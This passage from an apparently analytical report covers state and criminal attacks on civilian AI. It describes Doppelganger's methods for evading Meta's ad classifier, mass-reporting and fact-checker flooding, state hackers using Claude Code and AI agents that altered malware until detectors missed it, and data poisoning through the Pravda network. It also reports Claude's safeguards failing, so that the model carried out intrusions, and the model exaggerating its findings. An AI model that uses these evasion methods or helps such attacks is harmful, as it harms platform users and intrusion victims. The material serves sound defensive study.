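| Microsoft's share, Mandiant's times | 4% | 122 | 14 | 27% |
| Verizon's share, Mandiant's times | 15% | 122 | 14 | 61% |

The last two rows are rough because they combine samples from different companies and use medians where a total requires averages. The 14-day median also includes the espionage cases, so the figure for criminals is probably lower, which would raise the states' share. Long stays can change the result a lot. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that hides on equipment most security software can't monitor, stayed an average of 393 days. At that length, even Microsoft's 4% would amount to 54% of the days.

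The number of days a system is compromised does not measure the harm done. Ransomware can stop a hospital's work within hours, while Volt Typhoon's five-year footholds have caused no reported outage. Incident counts are better for estimating which attack an organisation is most likely to face, while compromised days are better for judging whether an intruder would have time to learn how a control system works or to alter the data a model will next be trained on.

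### Attacks that the counts miss

The counts probably include most large extortion attempts but miss an unknown number of state intrusions, because criminals who want a ransom have to tell their victims, while spies try to stay hidden. Mandiant found that the attackers revealed the break-in in 44% of ransomware cases, compared with 14% of all cases. Ransomware attackers also often name themselves, which helped Rottinger and colleagues find a public attribution for 23 of 41 ransomware attacks in the EU.

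Nobody knows what share of real intrusions investigators detect. If investigators in the invented example found every criminal intrusion but only half of the state intrusions, states would account for 10 of 105 intrusions, or 9.5% instead of 5%, and their share of compromised days would rise from 61% to 76%.

Investigators may also underestimate how long the intruders they do find have been there. Kutscher (2026) notes in *M-Trends 2026* that companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days. If such a company discovers an intruder on day 393, it has lost its records of the first 303 days, including the evidence of how the intruder got in.

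The counts also depend on what is recorded as a single attack. Chinese groups often exploit one flaw in a widely used product to enter many organisations at once. Because the victims are seldom publicly named, Rottinger and colleagues can usually record only one operation against a general sector. They tracked 34 operations attributed to China in 2025, only 4 of them against EU members. They think that missing disclosures hide many more victims, but say China may also be showing restraint towards the EU. Mandiant's figures have a similar problem. It reports that 16% of the "threat clusters" it observed were espionage groups and 41% were after money. A cluster is a set of activity that seems to have a common source, so one that attacked a hundred companies would count the same as one that attacked a single company.

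Every sample also depends on who supplied it. Mandiant and Microsoft see the organisations that call them in, which probably include few small-town waterworks. Verizon warns that its government data come from a limited number of contributors and are more prone to bias, and that governments often have to report more than companies do. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the share of manufacturing breaches with an espionage motive rose from 3% in Verizon's 2024 edition to 20% in the 2025 edition. It then fell to 15% in 2026. Spies may have changed their interests that fast, but a change in contributors could produce the same swing.

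CERT-EU thinks the share of cybercrime in its 2025 figures rose probably because it had expanded its monitoring with automation and AI, which let it see more crime. Detecting more crime would have lowered the share of espionage even if spies were as active as before.

CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, says information on attackers and their motives is scarce, fractured, or available only from private organisations at considerable cost. In response, the university built a public database, which held 16,382 events by February 2026, according to *The University of Maryland’s Cyber Events Database 2.0*.

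### Criminals and activists who work for states

All these shares are reliable only if investigators can tell a state attacker from a criminal or an activist. The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (2026) defines criminals by their wish for money and hacktivists by their political or social motives, but it defines nation-state attackers as belonging to a government agency, a military or an affiliate, so a group can easily meet two of these definitions.

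In April 2025 the pro-Russian group Z-Pentest broke into the controls of a Norwegian dam and held a valve fully open for hours before anyone noticed. The group calls itself hacktivist but is an offshoot of the GRU-backed CARR, so a researcher could reasonably code the attack as either activism or the work of a state affiliate.

NoName057(16), another pro-Russian group, affects the totals more, because Rottinger and colleagues found it to be the most active attacker in Europe. It mainly floods websites with traffic from volunteers' computers. Analysts in 2022 and 2023 mostly took it for a group of independent activists. In December 2025 the United States and its partners judged that a youth-monitoring centre created on the Kremlin's behalf had set it up, and that the centre's employees helped pay for its servers and choose its targets. If researchers counted all its attacks as state attacks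 instead of activist ones, the state share in Europe would jump, although the attacks would be the same. The average skill of state attackers would also fall, because most of those attacks were brief and crude.

Some states use criminal methods for cover or income. Rottinger and colleagues report that Chinese state-linked groups have begun to use ransomware, in some cases possibly as a smokescreen for espionage. The Warlock ransomware group exploited two flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint before they were disclosed, when the only others known to be using them were two Chinese state groups. Analysts suspect a state connection because of this overlap and Warlock's professionalism. North Korean IT workers take remote jobs abroad under false identities to earn money for their government. They are after income, as criminals might be, but Mandiant found that they went unnoticed for a median of 122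 days, the same as spies.

Verizon's shares for criminals and states add up to 102%, which suggests that both appeared in a few of the same breaches. The real overlap could be much larger, since a state that hires criminals wants investigators to see only the criminals. Some breaches may also be wrongly blamed on states, because a company may find it less embarrassing to be breached by a foreign government than by an amateur.

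### What the counts cannot show about AI

None of these totals separates attacks on AI systems from other attacks, and the definitions would make that hard. If an intruder copied a model's weights, Verizon could count a breach but might list the weights only as internal data or secrets. Altering a few training examples discloses nothing, so Verizon would count it as an incident, not a breach. Fooling a content filter with a carefully worded post doesn't involve breaking into a network, so it would probably not appear in the data.

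Microsoft's latest annual report covers the year to June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), and a summary of the report lists the main techniques used against AI systems on its Azure cloud service (Microsoft, 2026). Malicious links that attackers feed to the AI made up 52% of the activity Microsoft observed. Prompts meant to bypass a model's safety rules made up 16%, abuse of the tools and agents connected to a model 12%, and abuse of identities and passwords 10%.

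These percentages are for types of technique, not types of attacker. A bored customer, a fraudster and an intelligence officer might all send the same request to get around a model's rules. The figures also come from one company's cloud customers. They are good evidence that people attack civilian AI, but they don't show whether any state does.

Verizon and the AI company Anthropic also counted 793 attackers whom Anthropic acted against for misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical attacker sought help with about 15 hacking techniques, and Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the attackers as high or critical risks. The count has little bearing on who attacks AI, because these attackers were using AI to attack other things.

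There is no military equivalent of Microsoft's figures. Without counts of attacks on AI in fielded weapons and of such systems at risk, nobody can calculate whether military AI faces state attackers more often than civilian AI does.

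## Platform disclosures and audits of state campaigns against content moderation

States routinely try to fool social media filters, a kind of civilian AI that incident counts mostly leave out. A platform's moderation system consists of the classifiers, rules and human reviewers it uses to find and remove forbidden content and accounts. Its opponents include influence operations, which are covert, coordinated efforts to shift opinion or debate through false accounts, sites or identities.

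A moderation classifier is probably the closest civilian match to the battlefield vision system in Kott's forecast, because an opponent studies it and manipulates its inputs. The classifier is more exposed in one respect, because its attackers usually get clearer feedback than an army that paints a tank to fool a drone's camera. Meta reviews most ads within 24 hours, so an attacker soon learns whether a disguise has worked and can try another.

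In most campaigns, attackers try to get forbidden content past the filter. They can also misuse complaint tools to have an opponent's posts removed, or send so many false leads that fact-checkers have less time for other work.

### How a campaign gets past the filter

An operator first needs accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network in France and Spain, probably run by freelancers for Russian clients. The network seems to have got some of its profiles from account farms, which create accounts in bulk for others to use. Other operators make their own accounts. The people behind Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, invented advertisers by combining random titles and names, such as "Prof. Abdullah Schulist".

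The operator then disguises the content. Doppelganger's ads replaced ordinary letters with similar-looking characters, which a person can read but a text filter may not recognise. Some ads led through a chain of redirects to a site set up to treat visitors differently by location, so a reviewer in another country might see something harmless. The freelancers avoided Meta's rules on political ads by paying only for patriotic ads with no political content. Once these ads had attracted followers, the network posted political content to those followers for free.

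Operators can change their content endlessly, so Meta looks mainly for suspicious behaviour, such as a few devices controlling many accounts. Every influence network in its report used generative AI, for purposes ranging from profile photos to automated comments, and Meta concluded that behavioural detection still worked against them. But the report covers only networks that Meta caught, so it is weak evidence that the method works against networks that hid their behaviour better.

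Some operators are trying to erase the difference between civilian and military adversaries. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They used ChatGPT to edit work reports, including a study of Facebook's recommendation, advertising and reporting tools. The study recommended using backup accounts and keeping each account's activity separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination.

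Removal rarely ends a campaign. *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026), an analysis by Google's threat researchers, found that pro-Russian operators often carry on after exposure and sometimes mock the people who exposed them. Meta similarly concludes that disruption displaces threats but rarely eliminates them.

### Doppelganger and Meta's ad filter

The Doppelganger campaign became known in 2022 for fake copies of newspaper websites, which it promoted through Facebook ads. That year Meta attributed it to the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian IT and public relations company. According to American sanctions documents, Russia's Presidential Administration sponsors the campaign and several contractors run it. The EU sanctioned the SDA in July 2023, the United States in March 2024 and Britain that October.

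*Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) examines leaked SDA planning documents, cartoons and 480 screenshots of the agency's Facebook ad accounts. Between May and July 2022, the ads in the screenshots appeared at least 15.2 million times and drew at least 74,000 clicks to propaganda sites. They cost about $48,000, or 65 cents a click.

The SDA could also turn cartoons into ads quickly. The researchers matched 76 of its cartoons to 360 ads, and 68% of those cartoons ran within a week of their creation. On 9 October 2023, two days after the Hamas-led attack on Israel, Meta approved ads that falsely accused Ukraine of selling weapons to terrorists. The ads reached more than 237,000 accounts in France and Germany.

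In the most revealing document, a set of meeting notes from June 2024, staff recorded that they could no longer run political ads on Facebook in Germany, but that loopholes remained in France, Italy and Poland. Harmless videos still got through ("our content is cats"), and the staff wanted to find out what percentage of a text could be political. At about that time, outside researchers noticed the similar-looking characters in the campaign's ads.

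A state contractor was looking for the point at which a civilian filter would start to reject its content. None of the break-ins at utilities included anything like this. The contractor's search is good evidence for step 2 of the argument for the resource view, that civilian AI is itself among the targets. The notes don't show whether software or human reviewers rejected each ad, but Meta relies heavily on automated review.

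*No Embargo in Sight*, an audit by the research group AI Forensics, measured how well that review worked. Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin trained a language model on more than 3,000 hand-labelled ads in 14 languages to recognise what Meta defines as political, then ran it on 30 million ads that began in January and February 2024 in 16 EU countries. Meta requires political advertisers to declare their ads, prove their identity and show who paid. The audit estimated that advertisers had not declared 66% of political ads, and that Meta had caught less than 5% of the undeclared ones. The estimated detection rate was 22.8% in Ireland, the only English-speaking country in the sample, and 3.9% in Hungary.

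Meta also wrongly treated some ads as political. In samples the researchers checked by hand, about 60% of the ads that Meta had treated as undeclared political ads did not seem to fit its definition.

The 5% figure depends on the researchers' own model, which they tested on a hand-built collection where political ads were presumably far more common than among ordinary ads. Across 30 million mostly commercial ads, even a low rate of false alarms could lead the model to label many nonpolitical ads as political, which would make Meta look worse than it was. In a simpler check that is less open to this problem, Meta caught 16.3% of 293 undeclared political ads in France that named President Macron.

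Most of the advertisers that Meta missed had probably just failed to tick a box and were not attackers. A state could therefore get past this filter easily, much as a default password made the Minnesota water systems easy to enter.

To find coordinated campaigns, the audit linked ads that were copies, translations or rewordings of one another. One network of 3,826 pages ran pro-Russian ads in France and Germany between August 2023 and March 2024. The ads reached 38 million accounts, but this total counts somebody who saw ten ads ten times. Meta moderated less than 20% of the ads. According to CNRS News' *Russian propaganda floods Europe’s social networks*, an interview with the lead researcher, users had already seen the messages at least 2.6 million times by the time Meta acted.

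CheckFirst's *Unchecked Political Ads*, a follow-up with AI Forensics, found at least 275 more pro-Russian ads that Meta had approved between 1 and 27 May 2024, shortly before the European elections. The ads reached about 3.1 million accounts in four countries, nearly half of them in Italy.

Meta, by contrast, reports that its systems quickly detect and block Doppelganger's ads, typically before anyone sees them. Both accounts could be true, because the audit covered only ads that ran. If the campaign submitted 20,000 ads and Meta blocked 80% of them in advance, 4,000 would run. If Meta then caught fewer than 800 of those, it would have blocked most of the campaign's ads but missed most of the ones that ran. Reconciling the real figures would require knowing how many ads the campaign submitted, which Meta does not disclose.

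By late 2024 the campaign's ads had become mostly images with a few words and no links, which suggests that Meta's defences had forced the campaign to give up its fake newspapers, at least in ads. In late January 2026 it stopped for more than a month. It returned in March to attack an opposition party before Hungary's election, and went back to its usual French and German audiences in late May.

The organisations behind Doppelganger have also started smaller campaigns. Meta removed two networks run by ANO Dialog, which Moscow's city government founded in 2019. One supported a pro-Russian billionaire before Armenia's election in June 2026. The other placed flattering articles about a Russian presidential envoy on American sites that publish for a fee, while surveying Americans about whether they liked him.

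### Spamouflage and its missing audience

Spamouflage, which Google calls DRAGONBRIDGE, is a network linked to China that posts huge amounts of material on many platforms. By early 2024, Google had removed more than 175,000 of its channels, blogs and other accounts (Butler, 2024, *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*). Most of what it posts has no political message. The rest reacts to the news, usually within a few weeks, or is prepared ahead of events such as elections.

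Almost nobody watches the videos that one state-backed network posts on YouTube. Google disabled more than 57,000 of the network's channels in 2023, and 80% of them had no subscribers. It also suspended more than 900,000 videos, 30% of which had no views. Most of the likes and comments came from other accounts in the network. Before Taiwan's election in January 2024, the operators posted thousands of videos and comments promoting a false "secret history" of the outgoing president, some with AI-generated newsreaders, but ordinary viewers ignored them.

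In a small part of the campaign, accounts on other platforms, mainly X, posed as Americans, copied real people's posts and joined groups whose members agree to follow one another. Mandiant found that these accounts attracted more people who seemed genuine.

Spamouflage is still active. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, reported in April 2026 that it was targeting elections to the Tibetan parliament-in-exile with growing sophistication. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the company closed 9,173 YouTube channels between April and June that belonged to one "coordinated inauthentic network" linked to China. Google does not name the network, but its description resembles Spamouflage.

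If it is the same network, Google is closing fewer channels than in 2023, when the average was more than 14,000 a quarter. This could mean the operators are less active, Google is stopping more of them when they sign up, or it is missing more of them. The number of removals isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because it depends on both the number of attacks and the share the platform detects.

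### Complaints and false leads

Meta defines mass reporting as the coordinated abuse of its reporting systems to get accounts or content wrongly taken down, usually to silence someone. The attacker doesn't have to post anything forbidden, so a filter that checks posts can't detect the attack.

The method relies on reviewers' mistakes. Suppose a reviewer wrongly upholds 2% of false complaints, and the platform judges each complaint separately. The chance that 50 false complaints will get an innocent post removed is then 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A platform can prevent most of these removals by treating all complaints about one post as a single case.

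Mistaken removals are common enough to exploit. Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that about one in ten pieces of content it removed had not broken its rules, although these were less than one in a thousand of all the pieces of content people posted.

There is little public evidence of how often states use false complaints to get posts removed. Meta's *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* page lists an end-of-year report on six networks that the company removed for covert influence, harassment and mass reporting. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's report studied Facebook's reporting tools, but OpenAI does not describe them using false complaints. A government could silence a critic with such complaints with little effort, and the victim might see only a notice that a post had broken the rules.

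Flooding fact-checkers is better documented, mainly because the fact-checkers receive the evidence. In Operation Overload, anonymous pro-Russian operators make up a story and spread copies of it across social media and websites to make it look popular, then write to journalists and fact-checkers asking them to check it. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, the first of three reports by the Finnish company, counted more than 800 organisations that the operators had contacted through nearly 2,400 tweets and over 200 emails. Nordot reported that fact-checkers had published more than 250 articles mentioning the planted stories.

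The method exploits the fact that inventing a story takes less work than checking it. If each of those articles took half a day, the fact-checkers spent 125 working days on stories the operators had invented for them. Some fact-checking organisations also review posts for Meta, so wasting their time could weaken moderation as well as journalism. Publishing a correction may also help the operators by spreading the story to people who would not otherwise have seen it.

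By the third report, CheckFirst had recorded over 700 more emails and nearly 600 false items since September 2024, many of them made with AI. But the campaign's growth did not necessarily make it more effective. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* found that the operation had much less effect on fact-checkers in Southeast Europe once they learned to recognise it. Unlike a classifier, they could discuss the emails with colleagues and decide to ignore them.

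The operators met very different resistance from three social media companies, though their budget and methods were the same. WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reported that TikTok had removed the accounts that CheckFirst identified and Bluesky had suspended 65% of them. The researchers said that X had taken minimal action.

CheckFirst links Overload to the Kremlin. Sadowski and Wahlstrom describe it as a pro-Russian campaign that began in support of the war in Ukraine, and they warn that some pro-Russian groups act without explicit direction from the government. The evidence that a state runs the campaign is thus weaker for Overload than for Doppelganger, where investigators have the contractor's own files.

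### What the platforms no longer publish

Most of these findings depend on what companies choose to disclose, and some companies now disclose less often. Meta published threat reports every quarter until May 2025. That August, Meta (2025) announced a change of format, and the next report listed in Meta (2026) is from December. Meta has published them twice a year since then. It also now reports its wider figures on content removal every six months instead of every quarter.

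A six-month reporting gap matters because a campaign can start and finish within it. Doppelganger paused in January 2026, returned in March and worked on the Hungarian election, but the report covering these events did not come out until August.

Google still publishes a bulletin every quarter, but the latest one gives only the number of channels or sites Google acted against, their languages and their political themes. Many entries don't name a country. The bulletin has no figures on views and subscribers like those from 2024, so readers can't tell how many people the 9,173 Chinese channels reached. TikTok told WIRED that it reports on influence operations every month.

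Researchers can partly make up for this with Meta's Ad Library, a public archive that EU law requires. AI Forensics praised it as more complete than the equivalents from X, Snapchat and Bing. But Meta deletes ads from the archive a year after a campaign ends. Researchers could match the leaked cartoons to ads only because AI Forensics and another group, Reset Tech, had saved their own copies.

The archive also does not show how many people clicked. For ads between August 2023 and October 2024, the leak study's estimate assumes that the SDA's click rate from 2022 still applied. The study gives a total of 192,000 clicks in one place and 123,000 in another, so both figures are rough at best.

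### State campaigns compared with spam

On the resource view, a filter facing a state should be under more pressure than one facing ordinary spammers. The table lists some of the networks in Meta's 2026 report, all of which Meta removed. A dash means that Meta gave no figure.

| Network | Likely operator | Accounts, Pages and groups | Facebook Page followers | Instagram followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
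| Gift-card fraud | Scammers, mainly in Nigeria | Over 500,000 | – | – |
| Unused accounts | Supplier to scammers, mainly in Pakistan | Over 575,000 | – | – |
| Influence for hire | People in Israel, for several clients | 1,263 | 32,500 | 248,000 |
| Armenian election | ANO Dialog | 51 | 9,600 | 10,400 |
| France and Africa | Freelancers, probably for Russians | 38 | 184,200 | 5,400 |
| American politics | People in Iran | 35 | – | 79,400 |
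| Fake think tank | People in Russia | 24 | 200 | 200 |
| Fake news brands | SDA | 21 | 1,300 | – |

The scam networks were thousands of times larger than the Russian and Iranian ones. In May 2026, Meta worked with police and other companies against scam centres and removed more than 1.4 million assets, its term for accounts, Pages and groups. Scammers test Meta's filters with far more accounts than any government is known to, although a few well-made accounts can be harder to detect than half a million crude ones.

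Scammers also seem to have been better at evading moderation than the pro-Russian campaign. The AI Forensics audit found a cryptocurrency scam whose ads reached at least 128 million accounts in ten EU countries in two months. Meta moderated less than 0.1% of the scam's ads, compared with just under 20% of the pro-Russian ads. Meta had been looking for Doppelganger since 2022, so it may have recognised that campaign's ads more easily. The scam's ads may also have looked more like ordinary advertising.

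Both kinds of operator use similar methods. The gift-card network posted AI-generated images to attract comments, ran many accounts from a few devices, and put codes in its posts to track them, much as a marketing firm would. The supplier in Pakistan stored accounts so they would look old and trustworthy when used. Meta caught the supplier partly because the supplier's software had generated Hindi names that no Hindi speaker would use.

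The earlier inequality may explain why a state's wealth matters so little here. Posting costs almost nothing, and the usual penalty is losing an account, so the cost of trying and the expected retaliation are both close to zero. Almost anyone with something to gain will then attack, whether or not a government pays them. The researchers estimate that the SDA paid Meta about $330,000 for ads after the EU sanctioned it, although sanctions should have raised the penalty. They estimate that all the ads they could trace from mid-2022 to mid-2024 cost about $455,000, which an ordinary business could afford.

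State backing does seem to let attackers persist without results. A scammer who pays 65 cents a click for ads and cheats one visitor in every thousand must take more than $650 from each victim to make a profit. Spamouflage has posted for years to almost no audience, and a business with those results would have closed. But Sadowski and Wahlstrom point out that even Russia's covert campaigns have limited resources and concentrate on a few regions.

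A political sponsor also chooses different targets and times than a scammer does. Doppelganger turned to Hungary for an election, whereas the gift-card scammers targeted Americans with money. Political content is harder to filter. A platform can ban fake giveaways outright, but some citizens sincerely hold most of the views a foreign government wants to promote. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's report posted that data centres were raising household electricity bills, and linked to genuine news stories. A classifier that removed this argument would also remove posts by Americans who were making it. OpenAI is not neutral in that debate, but this doesn't affect its evidence about the fake accounts.

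States can pressure the company as well as its filter. A separate group of fake accounts, which OpenAI connects to another Chinese campaign, falsely claimed that hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI compares this to earlier Chinese campaigns against Western rare-earth mining companies. The posts got little or no attention, so they are better evidence of intent than of harm. Unlike a spammer, a government can also block a service or threaten its local staff.

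An operator does not have to be a state to do any of this. In June 2026 DFRLab described a Chinese network and a domestic one that were exploiting the same Facebook pages in the Philippines. Many of the closed channels in Google's latest bulletin promoted political parties in their own countries, including 992 in one Indian campaign. The for-hire network in Israel had more Instagram followers than any of the Russian or Iranian networks in the table.

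These comparisons count against the sector view, since a civilian classifier can face a determined opponent who adapts to it. They also weaken the claim that state backing explains the pressure, because Meta's filters would still need to withstand deliberate deception if every government stopped its campaigns.

### Fooling a filter and changing a mind

To change an opinion, an ad has to pass review, reach someone, hold their attention and persuade them, but the published figures mostly cover the first two steps. In the SDA's screenshots from 2022, an average of 0.57% of the people reached clicked on the link. Nobody knows how many of those who clicked believed what they read, and a few may have been researchers.

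Follower counts are only slightly better evidence. Most of the freelancers' 184,200 Page followers had signed up for patriotic posts and may have ignored the politics that came later. Some followers of any such network are probably fake. OpenAI gave the Chinese campaigns the lowest rating on a scale of how far an operation spreads, because it found no sign of them beyond one platform.

A small audience doesn't prove that the filter worked. Many of Spamouflage's videos may have had no views because Google removed them quickly, or because they were robotic and dull. Butler does not say how long they stayed up. The share of uploads that the classifier missed at first would be more useful for judging the pressure on it.

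In an internal document, the SDA calculated what share of fact-checkers' articles in France, Germany, Italy and Spain from January to September 2023 concerned its stories. It treated a high share as proof that the campaign was working, and recommended expanding in Italy and Spain. The agency also collected foreign press coverage of Doppelganger for a report on its work. A contractor that can present its exposure to its client as a success has a reason to keep attacking content moderation even if it never changes anyone's mind.

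## Reports of state action against civilian AI models and their makers

The Social Design Agency, a state contractor, was working directly against civilian AI when it looked for the limits of Facebook's ad review. Chatbots and coding assistants give governments more options. Hackers can misuse a model to attack somebody else, propagandists can publish material for it to absorb, and spies can try to steal or copy it. A state could also tamper with AI that helps run a utility. So far, state involvement is best documented for misuse.

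### State hackers who misuse commercial models

AI companies train their models to refuse to help with hacking, and they watch for customers who attempt it. A hacker who uses a chatbot to break into a ministry therefore has to get past both defences, even without wanting to damage the chatbot. Ordinary users who want forbidden answers have to do the same, much as Doppelganger's ads had to get past Meta's safeguards.

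Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as finding weak points, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one typical sequence, they spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of the model's work.

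Claude's safeguards failed at first, and the model carried out attacks until their sustained pace exposed the group in mid-September 2025. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts. Claude's mistakes also slowed the hackers, who had to check its results because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes produced passwords that didn't work.

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a Russian operation that had automated much more. Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group the American and British governments link to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly ministries, embassies, military bodies and defence companies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components.

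They also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out its design, parts and suppliers. This is close to the evidence needed to support the sector view, because an enemy who understands a vision system is better able to fool it. But Anthropic does not describe anyone using the knowledge against a drone in flight.

The same group attacked plainly civilian organisations. It broke into at least three companies that run hotel wifi, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It attacked the wifi companies to reach particular hotel guests, especially Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Like Volt Typhoon, the group attacked both the civilian and military sectors but often chose civilian victims for their military connections.

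The Russian group's AI agents also checked whether security products recognised its malware, and kept altering it until the products no longer did. Anthropic doesn't specify how the products worked, but many such products use machine learning. If these did, a state-backed group was automatically adapting its inputs to evade civilian classifiers, as in Kott's forecast for the battlefield.

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that groups linked to China and North Korea were using AI to look for software flaws. One of them, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check that attack code worked. A suspected Chinese group ran AI hacking agents against a Japanese technology company. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) also describes an Iranian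 group that used AI to find email addresses and write convincing messages in local languages. The November edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompts to autonomous teams of agents.

Criminals and activists are doing much the same. The first zero-day attack code that Google believes was developed with AI belonged to criminals, who planned to use it against many victims at once. Google's early discovery of the code may have prevented this. The table compares four operations that Anthropic has described.

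| Operator | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | About 30 organisations | A handful of break-ins |
| Russian state-linked group, 2026 | More than 20 organisations | Email from at least eight organisations, plus drone technology |
| One French-speaking activist, 2026 | 42 political parties, media outlets and related bodies | Internal access to at least 14 |
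| Russian-speaking criminal, 2026 | About 30 AI companies in four days | No total given |

The activist worked alone and ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Anthropic concludes that AI has given states, criminals and activists much the same abilities, and that intent now distinguishes them better than sophistication. The table supports this only weakly, because Anthropic picked its most notable cases and a party's website is usually easier to break into than a foreign ministry. The table does show that a model's safeguards may have to stop an ambitious campaign by one person without government backing.

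Attribution can also be difficult when the group is this small. Anthropic describes a sustained espionage operation by Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, who targeted about 50 organisations, including foreign government agencies. Their automated research into network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. But two of the operators were undergraduates, one of them was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a security company, and the group's hands-on break-ins were all at Chinese organisations. They may have been working for the state, hoping to work for it, or selling to any buyer.

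A model's refusal to help does not always stop an operation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT would not help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user asked it to edit status reports on a wider effort against critics of the Chinese government, an effort OpenAI judged to be large and expensive. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. If one company's model refuses, they may turn to another's.

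Claude refused to name real people as militants for a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic who wanted the security forces to act against them. The propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic links this person to an influence organisation thought to have been under the SVR's control since late 2023. The operation broadcast daily on a local radio station, and Anthropic rated its reach at four on a six-step scale. It gave a two to a French advertising agency that had no radio station but had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites.

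OpenAI, too, usually bans the accounts. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers a group of Chinese-language accounts that sought help with phishing and malware. In August 2026, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a ban on Russian accounts promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. As with the platforms' removals, these bans don't show how much the company missed.

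### Propaganda published for chatbots to absorb

The Pravda network is a large collection of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. Few people seem to read them, so some researchers suspect that the network is partly meant for machines. Its articles could end up in a chatbot's training text or in the search results it consults before answering. False claims in search results are easier to deal with because the chatbot's maker can block the site, while those in the training text may stay in the model until the maker trains a new one.

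Two studies differ on how often this works. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested leading chatbots in a 2025 audit and found that they often repeated false claims the network had spread. A study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year found that chatbots did this much less often. It attributed these cases to gaps in the available sources, since a chatbot that searches for a rumour will mostly find the people spreading it if hardly any reliable site has covered it.

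The studies used different questions, which could account for much of their disagreement even if the chatbots behaved identically in both. NewsGuard put each false claim to the chatbots as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The Harvard study's questions were closer to what an ordinary user might ask. To use invented figures, if a chatbot repeated a claim in 5% of answers to neutral questions, 25% of answers to leading ones and 60% of answers to people who wanted to spread it, an audit that used all three equally would report (5 + 25 + 60) ÷ 3 = 30%, compared with 5% for an audit that used only neutral questions.

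The lower figure would better reflect what most users see, while the higher one would matter more to anyone worried about propagandists using chatbots to write. But a chatbot can write a false article without drawing on the Pravda network, since the request already contains the claim.

Neither kind of audit can easily show that the network caused a false answer, because the same claims also circulate on social media and in Russian state outlets. A stronger test would follow a claim that appeared only on the network's sites and compare the chatbots' answers before and after publication. For now, the main evidence that Russia is manipulating chatbots this way is the volume of material and its apparent lack of human readers. But Spamouflage also produced a large volume of material that almost nobody read, and it started well before chatbots were popular.

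### Theft and copying of models

Google (2026) reported in February that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threats, hacking groups that usually work for states. It had seen frequent attempts to copy its models, but these came from private companies around the world. This is one of the few direct statements on whether states attack civilian AI itself, and it counts against the resource view's second step. However, it covers only what one company had noticed by then, and careful state attackers would try to avoid detection.

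In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files he took described the computers and software Google uses to train and run AI, not the weights of a model. Under American law, economic espionage requires intent to benefit a foreign government or its agents. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the government ordered the theft, so the conviction does not show that it did.

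The stated goal of the criminal in the table above was to get a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. This person or group had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial companies, then stole API keys for several AI providers from a company that sells AI services, and went on to attack about 30 AI companies. Anthropic reports that the criminal tried more than a dozen routes to the unreleased model and that all of them failed. The criminal never got into Anthropic's own systems.

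Other criminals have attacked the software around AI models. According to SecurityWeek, a group called TeamPCP has tampered with widely used collections of open-source software since March 2026, and has more than half a dozen ways of targeting or exploiting AI tools and open-source development. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the attackers tried to move from the compromised AI software into the victims' wider networks, in some cases to demand a ransom. A state could use the same entry point, but Google's example involves criminals.

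Most of the public argument about states and AI theft concerns distillation, which copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. A developer asks a strong model a large number of questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models, which saves a lot of computing. American companies object when a competitor does it to their models in secret, through false accounts and in breach of their terms.

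Just Security, a law and policy journal, traces the accusations to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies early in 2026, and that the White House joined them in April.

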